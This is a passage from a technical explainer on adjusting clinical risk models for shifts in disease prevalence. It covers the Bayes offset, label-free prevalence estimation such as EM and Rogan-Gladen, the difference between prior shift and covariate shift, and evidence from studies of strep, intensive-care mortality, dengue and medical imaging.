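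Selective testing causes a similar error. In the strep study by Fine and colleagues, the clinics tested all patients with a sore throat, and 25% of those aged 15 or over were positive. If the clinics had tested only patients with a Centor score of two or more, about 34% would have been positive, based on the published score distributions. Fine and colleagues warn that surveillance data would weaken if doctors stopped testing low-risk patients when strep was rare, and they recommend testing some patients at random every week.

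Sampling error adds to this. The standard error of a prevalence estimated from *n* patients is √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*). The table shows the effect of this error at the second hospital if 5% of the sample have the disease. The last column gives the resulting range for the patient whose risk should be 12.3%.

| Patients with a known diagnosis | Cases | 95% interval for prevalence | Resulting range for one patient's risk |
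|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 6% to 25% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 8% to 18% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% | 10% to 16% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 4.4% to 5.6% | 11% to 14% |

For a rare disease, the standard error of the offset is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases, so precision depends on how many cases staff find. The same error affects every patient's score, so scoring more patients does not average it out.

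### Fourteen days of strep tests

Fine and colleagues used surveillance data from nine local markets to follow a prevalence that changes from week to week. For each visit, they calculated the share of strep tests in the same market that had been positive over the previous 14 days. In the last week of December 2007, the weekly rate was below 20% in three markets and above 30% in two.

They then added a point to patients' Centor scores when the local rate was high and subtracted one when it was low. Counting a three as a two when the rate was below 20% meant testing those patients before giving antibiotics. They estimated that this would spare 166,616 US patients a year from unnecessary antibiotics and miss 18,812 infections. Counting a one as a two when the rate was above 30% would find 62,537 more infections and lead to treatment for 18,446 uninfected patients. Counting a two as a three above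 the same rate looked much worse, because it would treat 29,450 more infections but give antibiotics to 312,077 uninfected patients.

A one-point change is cruder than the Bayes correction. Fine and colleagues did not test the correction, but their published figures allow a rough check of it. The score distributions in infected and uninfected patients give a likelihood ratio (LR) for each score. From this ratio, the formula predicts that the positive rate should rise with prevalence *t* at a rate of LR / (*t* × LR + 1 − *t*)². The predictions in this table are new calculations from their data at a prevalence of 25%, and the observed figures are their regression slopes.

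| Centor score | Likelihood ratio | Predicted rise per 10-point rise in prevalence | Observed rise per 10-point rise in the 14-day rate | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 12.5 points | 12.1 points | 0.97 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 13.0 points | 8.8 points | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 9.9 points | 6.4 points | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 6.3 points | 3.7 points | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 4.4 points | 2.9 points | 0.66 |

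The formula correctly predicts the direction of the change but overstates its size by a similar proportion for scores of zero to three. This could happen if the prevalence among the scored patients moved only about two-thirds as much as the 14-day rate. That is plausible because the rate covered the previous two weeks, contained sampling noise, and included children under 15, who made up 38% of visits but were left out of the analysis of scores. A score of four doesn't fit this pattern, but its likelihood ratio is imprecise because only about 3% of uninfected patients had that score. In the third of the data that Fine and colleagues set aside for validation, the slope for a score of four was lower, at 9.9 points.

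The formula seems to overcorrect when the local rate is very low or very high. When the rate was below 15%, 33% of patients with a score of three had strep, but the formula predicts at most 28%. When the rate was above 35%, 33% of patients with a score of two had strep, but the formula predicts at least 34%. The Bayes correction itself may well be sound here, and the error may come from the local rate used as its input. However, these figures cannot rule out that the symptoms of infected or uninfected patients also changed during outbreaks. A clinic using such a rate would probably get better predictions if it counted only the age group it scores and adjusted extreme values towards the long-run average.

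### Estimating prevalence without diagnoses

A hospital that has no diagnoses can try to estimate the prevalence from the model's outputs. The method of Saerens and colleagues applies the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general procedure for data with missing values, which here are the diagnoses. Staff begin with a guess, usually the source prevalence, and correct every patient's risk to it. They then take the average of the corrected risks as the next guess, and repeat the two steps until the guess stops changing.

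At the second hospital, the first guess is the source prevalence of 20%, so the first correction changes nothing and the average risk is 15.2%. In the next iteration, staff correct from 20% to 15.2%, which multiplies every patient's odds by 0.72. This lowers the risk of the patient at 40% to 32% and the average risk to 12.3%. The next guesses are 10.4% and 9.0%, and after ten iterations the estimate is about 6%, approaching the true 5%. The estimate stops changing when the guess equals the average corrected risk, which is the condition derived earlier.

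The procedure finds the prevalence that makes the observed outputs most probable. With *pᵢ* for patient *i*'s uncorrected risk, it maximises:

*Σᵢ log [ t × pᵢ / s + (1 − t) × (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − s) ]*

Saerens and colleagues cautioned that EM might stop at a local maximum. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that the function EM maximizes is concave, so any maximum it reaches is a global maximum. They also proved that if *s* were anything other than the average prediction on source patients, EM would estimate a change in prevalence even if none had occurred.

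EM needs many more patients than a count of diagnoses does. In the running example, where the AUC is 0.86, each patient whose diagnosis is unknown provides about 17% as much information about prevalence as one whose diagnosis is known, so the hospital would need about six times as many patients for the same precision, even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

An older method uses only the share of patients above a threshold. That share is made up of true and false positives:

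*share above threshold = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving for *t* gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

*t = (share above threshold + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose the threshold in the running example is a source risk of 20%, where sensitivity and specificity are both 77.3%. At the second hospital, 25.4% of patients are above this threshold, so the estimated prevalence there is (0.254 + 0.773 − 1) / 0.547, or 5%. In a small sample the estimate can be negative, because the number of patients above the threshold may, by chance, be lower than the expected number of false positives.

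With several diagnoses, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each diagnosis for patients with each true diagnosis. Black-box shift estimation, a popular machine-learning version, solves the resulting equations and sets negative estimates to zero. It doesn't need calibrated risks, because it measures the model's errors on labelled source patients. But reducing each risk to a yes or no discards information. With 1,000 patients at the second hospital, the standard error of the estimated prevalence would be about 0.7 percentage points using diagnoses, 1.7 using EM and 2.5 using the Rogan-Gladen estimator at this threshold.

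### How well the label-free estimates have worked

Saerens and colleagues compared EM and the confusion-matrix method on three small medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 patients from each class, tested them on groups with a prevalence of 20%, and averaged the results over 100 networks.

| Dataset | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected with EM | Accuracy, corrected with true prevalence |
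|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM came closer on two of the three datasets and achieved most of the possible gain in accuracy on diabetes and liver disorders. But accuracy depends only on whether each risk falls on the right side of a threshold, so it is weak evidence that the risks themselves were right.

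In a separate test on artificial data, both methods were biased towards the training prevalence of 50%. When the true prevalence was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. Reducing the test group from 1,000 to 100 hardly changed the average estimates, which suggests that a smaller group adds little bias. However, the averages don't show how much single estimates vary, which matters because a hospital has only one estimate.

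Poor calibration is a particular problem for EM. Alexandari and colleagues tested their remedy, temperature scaling with a constant for each class, on eye photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy. When they raised the share of healthy photographs from 73% in the source data to 90%, uncalibrated EM was the least accurate method at the largest sample size, with a typical error of roughly 0.24 in the ratio of new to old class shares. After calibration, EM was the most accurate, with an error of about 0.10. When they lowered the healthy share to 50%, EM beat the confusion-matrix methods with or without calibration. Calibrating first also roughly doubled how much the correction improved accuracy, from 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points at 50% healthy and from 1.6 to 3.7 at 90%.

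*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a newer method that beat EM on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The method starts with the model's most confident predictions, then works through the rest, updating the class shares after each one. It gets its final estimate by counting the most likely class for each example. This suits a model that is nearly always right, but it looks risky for a clinical risk model. At the second hospital, fewer than 1% of patients have a corrected risk above 50%, so this count would put the prevalence below 1% even if every risk were correct.

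The October 2026 paper on typed decision models adds a simulation with deliberately distorted predictions. EM's estimates got worse as calibration worsened, but they stayed much closer to the true class shares than with no correction.

### The assumption all these methods share

EM and the confusion-matrix methods both assume prior shift, so they attribute any change in the distribution of risks to a change in prevalence.

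Small violations can cause large errors when the disease is rare. Suppose patients without the disease at the second hospital have slightly higher marker values, so that the specificity is 75% instead of 77.3%. The share of patients above the threshold rises to 27.6%, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate rises from 5% to 9.1%. The patient whose risk should be about 12% would get an estimate of 21%. EM would also overestimate the prevalence, because higher predicted risks raise its estimate.

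Saerens and colleagues recommend correcting for prevalence only if a statistical test shows that it has changed significantly. Their test compares how probable the new outputs are under the old prevalence and under the estimated one. In their artificial data, it detected every change they made. But it relies on the same assumption, so a different scanner or a new group of referred patients could also produce a significant result.

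A random sample of local patients with checked diagnoses gives an estimate of prevalence that does not rely on the model or assume prior shift. Those diagnoses can also be used to recalibrate the model directly. The Bayes correction still assumes prior shift, even when *t* is exactly right.

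## When is a change in prevalence the kind of change the formula assumes?

The correction is exact under prior shift. But prevalence can also fall because a clinic sees healthier people, or because better prevention lowers everyone's risk. The formula uses only the two prevalences, so it gives the same offset in each case, although the correct offsets differ.

### What has to stay the same

The main condition is that the findings have the same distribution in both settings within the diseased group and within the non-diseased group. (A stable likelihood ratio is enough, as explained earlier.) This is demanding because findings depend on what clinics do as well as on disease. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of photographs on which dermatologists have marked suspicious patches of skin. A model may learn to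 treat the marks as a sign of melanoma. It would then give the same melanomas lower risks at a clinic where doctors mark fewer patches, and no change to the starting odds would correct this.

Both settings must also measure the findings and define the outcome in the same way. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there gives different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements. A change of definition can be harder to notice. When the criteria for sepsis changed from signs of inflammation ("Sepsis-2") to signs of organ dysfunction ("Sepsis-3"), a hospital could have recorded a different prevalence among the same patients. Entering the new prevalence in the formula might correct the average risk, but the model would still predict the outcome as previously defined.

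The training data must include every kind of patient found in the target setting. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) formally states part of this condition, that every class in the target setting must also occur in the source setting. If a diagnosis never appeared in the training data, the ratio of its new share to its old share is undefined. The problem can be harder to notice in a model with only two classes. For example, before COVID-19 had its own diagnosis code, doctors recorded some cases as pneumonia. A pneumonia model trained in 2019 would have a usable source prevalence, but the patients recorded as having pneumonia would no longer resemble those in its training data.

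Finally, the model must be calibrated in the source setting, for the reasons given earlier.

### One fall in prevalence, three offsets

Suppose a model correctly assigns a 5% risk to half of its patients and a 35% risk to the other half, so the prevalence is 20%. At a new clinic the prevalence is 10%, so the formula gives an offset of logit(0.10) − logit(0.20) = −0.81, which multiplies every patient's odds by 0.44. Whether this adjustment is right depends on why the prevalence is lower.

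| Reason for the lower prevalence | Share of patients in the high-risk group | True risk, low-risk group | True risk, high-risk group | Correct offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | 45% | 2.3% | 19.3% | −0.81 |
| Covariate shift | 17% | 5% | 35% | 0 |
| Same fall in everyone's odds | 50% | 2.1% | 17.9% | −0.90 |

Under prior shift, the proportions of high-risk and low-risk patients within each class stay the same. Out of 1,000 source patients, 200 have the disease (175 in the high-risk group and 25 in the low-risk group) and 800 do not (325 in the high-risk group and 475 in the low-risk group). At a prevalence of 10%, there are 1,800 non-diseased patients for the same 200 diseased ones. In the same proportions as before, about 731 of the non-diseased patients are in the high-risk group and 1,069 are in the low-risk group. The high-risk group now has 175 cases among 906 patients,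 or 19.3%, which is what the formula gives.

Under covariate shift, the clinic sees fewer high-risk people. Prevalence is 10% when one patient in six has a 35% risk and the rest have a 5% risk. The original predictions are already correct. Applying the offset would lower a high-risk patient's predicted risk from 35% to 19.3% and the average predicted risk to 5.1%, about half the true prevalence. The check on average corrected risk would reveal this error.

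In the third case, something like a better preventive treatment multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, *x*, and the mix of patients stays at half and half. The source odds are 0.0526 and 0.538, so *x* has to satisfy:

*½ × 0.0526x / (1 + 0.0526x) + ½ × 0.538x / (1 + 0.538x) = 0.10*

The solution is 0.405, an offset of −0.90. With the formula's −0.81, the predicted risks would average 10.8%.

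Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari (2021), in *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models*, explain the gap between −0.81 and −0.90. When patients' risks differ, multiplying each person's odds by the same factor multiplies the odds of the group's average risk by a factor closer to 1. Comparing the two prevalences gives only the change in the average, which understates the change for each patient. In terms of the earlier derivation, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.15 to 1.96 for the high-risk group and from 0.21 to 0.19 for the low-risk group. Both are multiplied by about 0.91, which accounts for the difference of −0.09.

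The 2021 paper offers an approximate formula that uses the mean and variance of the predicted risks, and it gives −0.90 here. The paper also applies the formula to ACCEPT, a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. ACCEPT's developers built it from patients with previous flare-ups, 56% of whom had another within a year. Among 571 patients with no such history, 34% had one. Adjusting for prevalence alone would multiply the odds by 0.403, but the best-fitting factor was 0.358, and the approximate formula gave 0.362.

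The simple prevalence ratio is exact under prior shift, but it corrects too little if everyone's odds change by the same factor. Sadatsafavi and colleagues conclude that it always corrects too little, which is true only in the second case. We cannot tell from the ACCEPT data which case fits better, because the two correction factors differ by 0.12 on the log-odds scale and the standard error with 571 patients is about 0.09. Their warning applies more widely to a similar-looking shortcut, which compares the new prevalence with the model's average prediction *in the new setting* instead of with the source prevalence. In the two-group example under prior shift, that shortcut gives −0.72 instead of the correct −0.81.

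### Predicting causes and predicting effects

Van Amsterdam argues that which of these cases a hospital is likely to face depends on whether the model predicts a cause from its effects or an effect from its causes. He defines a shift in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, with no change in how they produce their effects.

In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings used to predict it. Researchers call this anti-causal prediction, because it runs from effects back to causes. A heart attack, for example, produces chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing, and it should do so in much the same way wherever the patient is seen. A cardiac centre sees more heart attacks than a general practice, so the difference between the two settings is a prior shift. A model moved from one to the other discriminates equally well but is miscalibrated, so it needs the correction.

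Prognosis usually runs in the causal direction, from present characteristics such as age and cholesterol to a future heart attack. A new clinic may have older patients, but a patient of a given age and cholesterol level should have the same risk there. Under this covariate shift, a perfectly calibrated model needs no correction if the new patients fall within the range of the training data, although its discrimination can change.

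Discrimination can change in this way even if the prevalence does not. In one of van Amsterdam's simulations, patients in general practice and in hospital both have an average risk of one third, but the hospital patients' risks are closer together. A perfect model would have an AUC of about 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital.

He tested the theory on 1,170 validations of 342 models from a registry of cardiovascular prediction models. For each validation, he calculated how much of the AUC's excess over 0.5 the model had gained or lost since its original publication. If the theory is right, this change should vary more among prognostic models than among diagnostic ones. Its variance was 8.2 times as large among prognostic models (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1).

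The result is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence for deciding when to correct a model. Only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models. The registry also had no usable data on calibration, so the test did not cover the part of the theory that matters most for the correction. And a stable AUC does not guarantee that the findings within each class are stable. In the two-group example, covariate shift lowers the sensitivity of a high-risk result from 87.5% to 58.3% and raises its specificity from 59.4% to 88.0%, while the AUC only falls from 0.734 to 0.731.

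Van Amsterdam concedes that many diagnostic models include causes as well as effects of the disease among their predictors. In the prostate cancer model described earlier, PSA and the MRI score are effects of the cancer, but age is a risk factor for it. Other predictors are neither causes nor effects. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, and a change in how many people smoke could disturb calibration and discrimination together.

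For models that include age alongside symptoms, *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes an intermediate assumption. The risk of disease at a given age may change, but patients of the same age and disease status have the same symptoms as before. Each age group then needs its own offset, calculated from its old and new prevalence. If prevalence falls from 30% to 15% in older patients and stays at 5% in younger ones, the offsets are −0.89 and zero. If the clinic has younger patients but prevalence at each age is unchanged, every offset is zero, even if overall prevalence has fallen. A hospital that knows its prevalence by age can therefore avoid one of the more likely mistakes, which is adjusting the model when only the age mix has changed.

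Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, point out that the advice to leave a prognostic model's predictions alone assumes that the causes missing from the model are equally common in both populations. Their example is APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In their simplified scheme, a person develops the disease only if they have either the variant or an alternative cause, such as the effects of smoking, and also some further necessary causes.

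In the source population, 10.9% of all people and 30% of carriers develop the disease. In the target population, all three kinds of cause are more common, and the true risks are 17.6% overall and 40% for carriers. For carriers, the unadjusted prediction is still 30%, and the prevalence correction gives 42.9%. A third method, which assumes that the odds of each kind of cause have risen by the same factor, gives 38.2%.

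The 2025 paper also reports simulations with 10,000 pairs of populations for each scenario, and no method was best in all of them. Leaving predictions alone was perfect when only the measured marker varied. When all the causes tended to rise and fall together, the prevalence correction did better than leaving predictions alone. The new method did better still, as expected, because those scenarios come close to its own assumption. The simulations use a single yes-or-no marker and partly invented figures, so they cannot show how often each situation arises in practice. But they do show that knowing whether a model is prognostic or diagnostic is not enough to decide whether to apply the correction.

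### Cystic fibrosis survival over two decades

*Evaluation of a five-year predicted survival model for cystic fibrosis* (Liou, Kartsonaki and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of a model whose odds were wrong by nearly the same factor for everyone. The model estimates the risk of death within five years for people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Its developers fitted it to US registry patients followed from 1993 to 1997. In four new groups, the last followed from 2011 to 2016, the calibration slope stayed between 1.03 and 1.06. With the slope fixed at 1, the best-fitting offset was between 0.52 and 0.61, so a single constant corrected most of the error.

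The prevalence formula would have given that constant the wrong sign. Five-year deaths fell from 12.7% in the original group to 7.3% in the last one, which implies an offset of −0.61, but the fitted offset was +0.54. For a patient with a predicted risk of 5%, the refitted model gives 8.3%, whereas the prevalence correction would have given 2.8%.

Patients in the later groups were much healthier at the start, with median lung function at 91% of the expected value, up from 68%. The model's median prediction had therefore already fallen from 3.6% to 1.1%. These predictions were too low, and the prevalence correction would have lowered them further.

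The passage of time does not seem to explain the positive offset. One of the four new groups was followed from 1993 to 1998, almost the same years as the original group, and already needed an offset of 0.52. Liou and colleagues assembled this group from cleaned registry records and counted the five years from each patient's first clinic visit instead of from 1 January. They attribute the underestimated deaths to excluding patients who had lung transplants, but the original group excluded them too. Much of the offset probably reflects differences in how they assembled the data, which would violate the condition about measurement and definitions.

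Comparing the new groups with one another avoids most of that problem. Between the 1993–1998 and 2011–2016 groups, deaths fell from 13.2% to 7.3%, but the fitted offset hardly changed (0.52 and 0.54). This is very close to covariate shift, because the patients were healthier but patients with the same findings had about the same risk as before. The prevalence formula would have subtracted 0.66 from everyone's log-odds, although almost no correction was needed.

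### What unlabelled scores can rule out

Liou and colleagues knew who had died, but a hospital that has only the model's outputs can still test whether prior shift is plausible. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) describes one such test. Under prior shift, the scores in the target setting must be a mixture of two known distributions, the source scores of diseased patients and those of non-diseased patients. The test finds the mixture closest to the new scores and measures the remaining gap, for example as the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. It then simulates data under prior shift to see how often chance would produce a gap as large.

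In the two-group example, 87.5% of diseased source patients are in the high-risk group, compared with 40.6% of non-diseased ones. Any mixture of the two must therefore have between 40.6% and 87.5% of its patients in that group. Under the covariate shift in the table, only 17% of patients are in that group, so with a reasonable number of patients the test would reject prior shift.

However, Vaz and colleagues note that the test cannot confirm prior shift. When everyone's odds fall by the same factor, the share of high-risk patients stays at 50%, as in the source setting, so the data pass the test and the EM algorithm would still estimate prevalence at 20%. A small covariate shift can also pass. If slightly fewer high-risk patients lowered the prevalence from 20% to 18%, 43.3% of patients would be in the high-risk group. That share fits a mixture with a prevalence of 5.8%, so a hospital relying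 on the scores would make a large correction when none was needed.

More unlabelled patients would not help, because labelled source data and unlabelled target data cannot determine the risks in the target setting without further assumptions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. In their example, the findings follow two bell curves, one for each class, much like the blood marker in the running example. The marker values at the second hospital fit a prior shift to a prevalence of 5%. They fit equally well a covariate shift to a prevalence of 15.2%, in which patients have lower marker values but the original risks are still correct. The patient with a predicted risk of 40% has a true risk of 12.3% under the prior shift and 40% under the covariate shift.

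Counting diagnoses can separate these two explanations, because 100 randomly chosen patients would include about 5 cases under one and 15 under the other. In the two-group example, the scores also help if staff know the prevalence. If it is 10%, the high-risk group would contain 45% of patients under prior shift and 50% if everyone's odds fell equally. Telling those apart reliably would take the scores of roughly 900 patients.

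*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for identifying the type of shift without labels. Because medical images contain more information than a single score, the method compares both the model's outputs and a general numerical summary of the images with those of a reference set. If either differs, it estimates the new prevalence and resamples the reference images to match. If the images no longer differ, it classifies the change as prior shift. If they still differ, covariate shift is present, possibly together with prior shift.

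Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and eye photographs. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of prior shifts and 85% of mixed shifts, which Butler and colleagues consider more common in healthcare than either type of shift alone. Tests on outputs alone, without the image summary, detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients.

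The researchers measured these success rates on shifts they created by resampling public datasets, so they knew each shift was of a type the method could recognise. Godau and colleagues ask users of their correction to verify first that the disease causes the appearance of the image, which requires medical knowledge as well as statistics. Even a perfect comparison of images would miss a change in risk among patients whose images look the same as before.

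## How well has the correction worked on clinical data?

Some researchers have tested the correction by removing patients with or without the disease from a dataset until the prevalence reaches the level they want. The remaining patients in each group are a random sample of the original group, so prior shift holds by construction, and the correction can hardly fail if the model was well calibrated to begin with. Others have tested the correction on patients from a different hospital or country, where the findings within each group may also differ. These tests are more informative because the correction can fail, but there are fewer of them.

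### Resampled coronary patients and medical images

In *The Effect of Disease-prevalence Adjustments on the Accuracy of a Logistic Prediction Model*, Morise, Diamond and colleagues (1996) fitted a logistic model for coronary artery disease to 1,824 patients who had had an exercise test and a coronary angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. They then drew random samples of these patients at different prevalences and measured misfit with a chi-square statistic, which grows as predicted and observed numbers of cases diverge. The statistic rose from 9 to 154 as the prevalence moved away from the original. After they adjusted the model's intercept, the highest value was 16.

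The chi-square statistic depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the errors, so these figures don't measure how many percentage points the risks were off by. The AUC also rose from 0.82 to 0.87 as the prevalence diverged, although random sampling within the diseased and non-diseased groups should leave it unchanged on average. Chance or some detail of the sampling may explain the rise.

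Godau and colleagues ran a much larger resampling test on 30 public image-classification tasks, including X-rays, MRI scans, eye photographs and endoscopy images. The datasets had between 1,200 and 121,583 images and two to eight classes. For each task, the team trained a neural network with balanced classes and set aside 30% of the images to represent the new setting. They drew test sets from these images so that the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest. With two classes, a ratio of 10 to 1 means the rarer class makes up 9% of the images instead of 50%.

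They compared five ways of handling the shift:

| Method | What it adjusts | Result as imbalance grew |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | Nothing | Calibration error generally rose |
| Temperature scaling | Spread of the predictions | Not sufficient |
| Temperature scaling, weighted by the new prevalences | Spread | Not sufficient |
| Affine scaling | Spread, plus a constant for each class | Not sufficient |
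| Affine scaling, weighted by the new prevalences | Spread, plus a constant for each class | Error stayed close to zero up to 10 to 1 |

The correction worked only when the method had both the constants and the new prevalences, as the earlier comparison of temperature scaling with the offset suggested.

Better calibration also led to better decisions. Godau and colleagues measured these by expected cost, which adds up the errors in each class, weighted by how common the class is and how much each error matters. They counted all errors equally, so the expected cost was the share of images that the model misclassified. In the 24 tasks with two classes, recalibrating before choosing the more probable class lowered this cost by an average of 25%.

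Decision thresholds tuned on the balanced development data did not transfer to the new prevalences. When the class ratio changes from 1:1 to 10:1, the formula reduces an uncorrected risk of 91% for the rarer class to 50%. Without correction, a threshold near 50% that worked well on balanced images would therefore assign far too many images to the rarer class.

Performance figures from the development data were also a poor guide to performance on the new data. The largest difference in accuracy between the development and new test sets was 0.18 without recalibration and 0.41 with it, so correcting the risks does not make an old accuracy figure valid. Accuracy can rise a lot when one class dominates, because always choosing that class is then often right. For the F1 score and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also summarize performance in one number, the largest differences were 0.46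 and 0.32 without recalibration and 0.35 and 0.27 with it. Choosing the most probable class was not the best rule for either measure. Expected cost gave reliable estimates of performance when the team calculated it with the new prevalences.

The team also repeated the experiments with slightly wrong prevalences, made by adding random noise to the true values, and the results still held. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) later added in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* that the new prevalences can be estimated accurately from the data.

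These experiments compare the methods fairly, because it was possible for temperature scaling to fail, and it did. But they do not show that prior shift describes well how two real hospitals differ, because the images in both settings came from the same dataset.

### Antibiotic resistance at four medical centres

The sore-throat study of 1986 was an early test in a different setting. Morise and colleagues added another by applying their coronary model to three geographically remote populations with different prevalences. After the adjustment, calibration improved by 87% and discrimination fell by 1%. If the 87% refers to the chi-square statistic, it is close to the 90% improvement in the resampled data (from 154 to 16), which would be impressive for patients from elsewhere. The small fall in discrimination is puzzling, because an offset cannot change the ranking of patients within a population.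 The fall could have come from pooling the three populations after giving each its own offset.

*ARMD-Predict* provides a more detailed test, using the antibiotic-resistance models described earlier. The developers trained each model on three of their four US medical centres, calibrated it on other patients from those centres, and applied it to the fourth. They then corrected the risks to the fourth centre's resistance rate. They repeated this with each centre left out in turn, which gave 20 combinations of centre and model.

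| Combinations | Number | Mean ECE before | Mean ECE after | Number improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence gap of at least 3 points | 5 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 4 |
| Smaller gap | 15 | about 0.038 | about 0.032 | 11 |
| All | 20 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 15 |

(The middle row is a new calculation from the other two.) In five combinations, the correction did not lower the ECE. The average benefit was modest, partly because prevalence differed little between centres. Across all antibiotics, between 18% and 23% of results were resistant at each centre.

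To study larger gaps, the developers resampled the predictions for the left-out centres. At a resistance rate of 40%, the correction lowered the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06. This test is slightly harder than ordinary resampling because, although the change in prevalence is artificial, the predictions come from centres the model had never seen, so any differences in the findings there remain. These differences may explain why the ECE did not fall to nearly zero.

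The developers tested what they call an "oracle" version of the correction, in which they supplied the actual resistance rate among the patients they were scoring. A hospital would have to estimate that rate from an antibiogram, a summary of past resistance results that might be out of date or cover different patients.

### Deaths in intensive care at 185 hospitals

The test with the most hospitals is *Prevalence Shift and ICU Mortality Miscalibration Across Institutions*. The figures here come from a summary on its author's personal website, which describes the paper as submitted. The author trained four types of model on 45,587 intensive-care patients, of whom 10.8% died, from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. The author then tested the models on 159,224 patients from 185 hospitals in eICU, a US database. Mortality at these hospitals ranged from 0% to 19.7%, with a mean of 5.2%.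 The author corrected the predicted risks to each hospital's own mortality rate.

| Model | Mean ECE before | Mean ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.071 | 0.027 | 62% |
| XGBoost | 0.080 | 0.028 | 65% |
| LightGBM | 0.085 | 0.037 | 56% |
| Random forest | 0.464 | 0.261 | 44% |

For comparison, the study recalibrated the models using the actual outcomes of 30% of each hospital's patients. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reached an ECE of about 0.022 to 0.024. The summary describes the prevalence correction as roughly equivalent. That is fair for logistic regression and XGBoost, but LightGBM's ECE after the correction was more than 50% higher than with recalibration.

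The ECE fell by 24.5% at hospitals whose mortality was close to 10.8%, by 68.9% where mortality differed from that by 5 to 10 percentage points, and by 93.5% where it differed by more than 10. The last figure overstates the benefit. No hospital had a mortality above 19.7%, so the hospitals in that group all had a mortality below 0.8%. Correcting to such a low rate pushes almost every predicted risk towards zero. At a hospital with no deaths, every risk becomes exactly zero, so the ECE is perfect even though the predictions don't distinguish between patients.

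The same problem affects the other results to a lesser degree. The ECE can never be smaller than the gap between the average predicted risk and the observed prevalence, so a method that closes this gap will usually lower the ECE. If doctors gave every patient the hospital's true mortality rate as their risk, the ECE would be zero, but the AUC would be 0.5. A fall in ECE is therefore weaker evidence when researchers supply the true prevalence than when they have to estimate it beforehand.

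The author estimates that differences in prevalence explain about 55 to 65% of the calibration error in the three better models. This range nearly matches the reductions in the table, so it appears to restate them rather than add separate evidence. Some of the remaining error is noise. An average hospital contributed about 860 patients and 45 deaths, and with so few deaths even perfect predictions would probably have an ECE of around 0.01.

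The random forest did much worse. The author attributes this to overconfidence unrelated to prevalence, but a wrong source prevalence is another possibility. Average mortality was 5.2% and the forest's ECE was 0.464, so its predictions probably averaged about 52%. Balancing the classes during training could produce such predictions. Correcting a 52% risk from a prevalence of 10.8% to 5.2% gives 33%, which is still 27 points too high, close to the reported error of 0.261. If the forest had learned a prevalence of 50%, the right offset would have been about −2.9, but the one applied at an average hospital was only −0.8.

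The summary also describes a resampling experiment in which the error rose steadily with the prevalence gap, and the correction reduced it to nearly zero at every gap. In the real hospitals, however, the same method left an ECE of about 0.03.

### Dengue, thyroid nodules and heart disease

The correction has a more mixed record in dengue. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, used data from Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Malaysia. They trained a logistic model on each dataset, with age, white blood cell count and platelet count as predictors, and tested it on the others. Adjusting for prevalence improved calibration in 20 of 28 pairs of training and test data.

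The pairs differed greatly in how much correction they needed. About 30% of patients had dengue in the Vietnamese dataset and 31% in the Indonesian one, so the correction multiplies the odds by only 1.08 and can do little good or harm. Prevalence was 61% in the Thai dataset and 16% in the Philippine one, so moving a model from the first to the second requires dividing each patient's odds by about eight. But the datasets differed in more than prevalence. The Vietnamese and Thai patients were all children, and the Malaysian patients were all adults. A change in prevalence alone would have left each model's AUC unchanged, but the AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 on the datasets used for training and fell as low as 0.55 on others.

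The prevalence can also rise. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* describes a model that predicts thyroid cancer from ultrasound images. In that study, 26.1% of the development patients and 47.8% of the test patients had a malignant nodule. The developers calibrated the model with temperature scaling, then added the offset, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. The offset lowered the ECE on the test patients by 39%. Here too, the developers took the target prevalence from the test patients.

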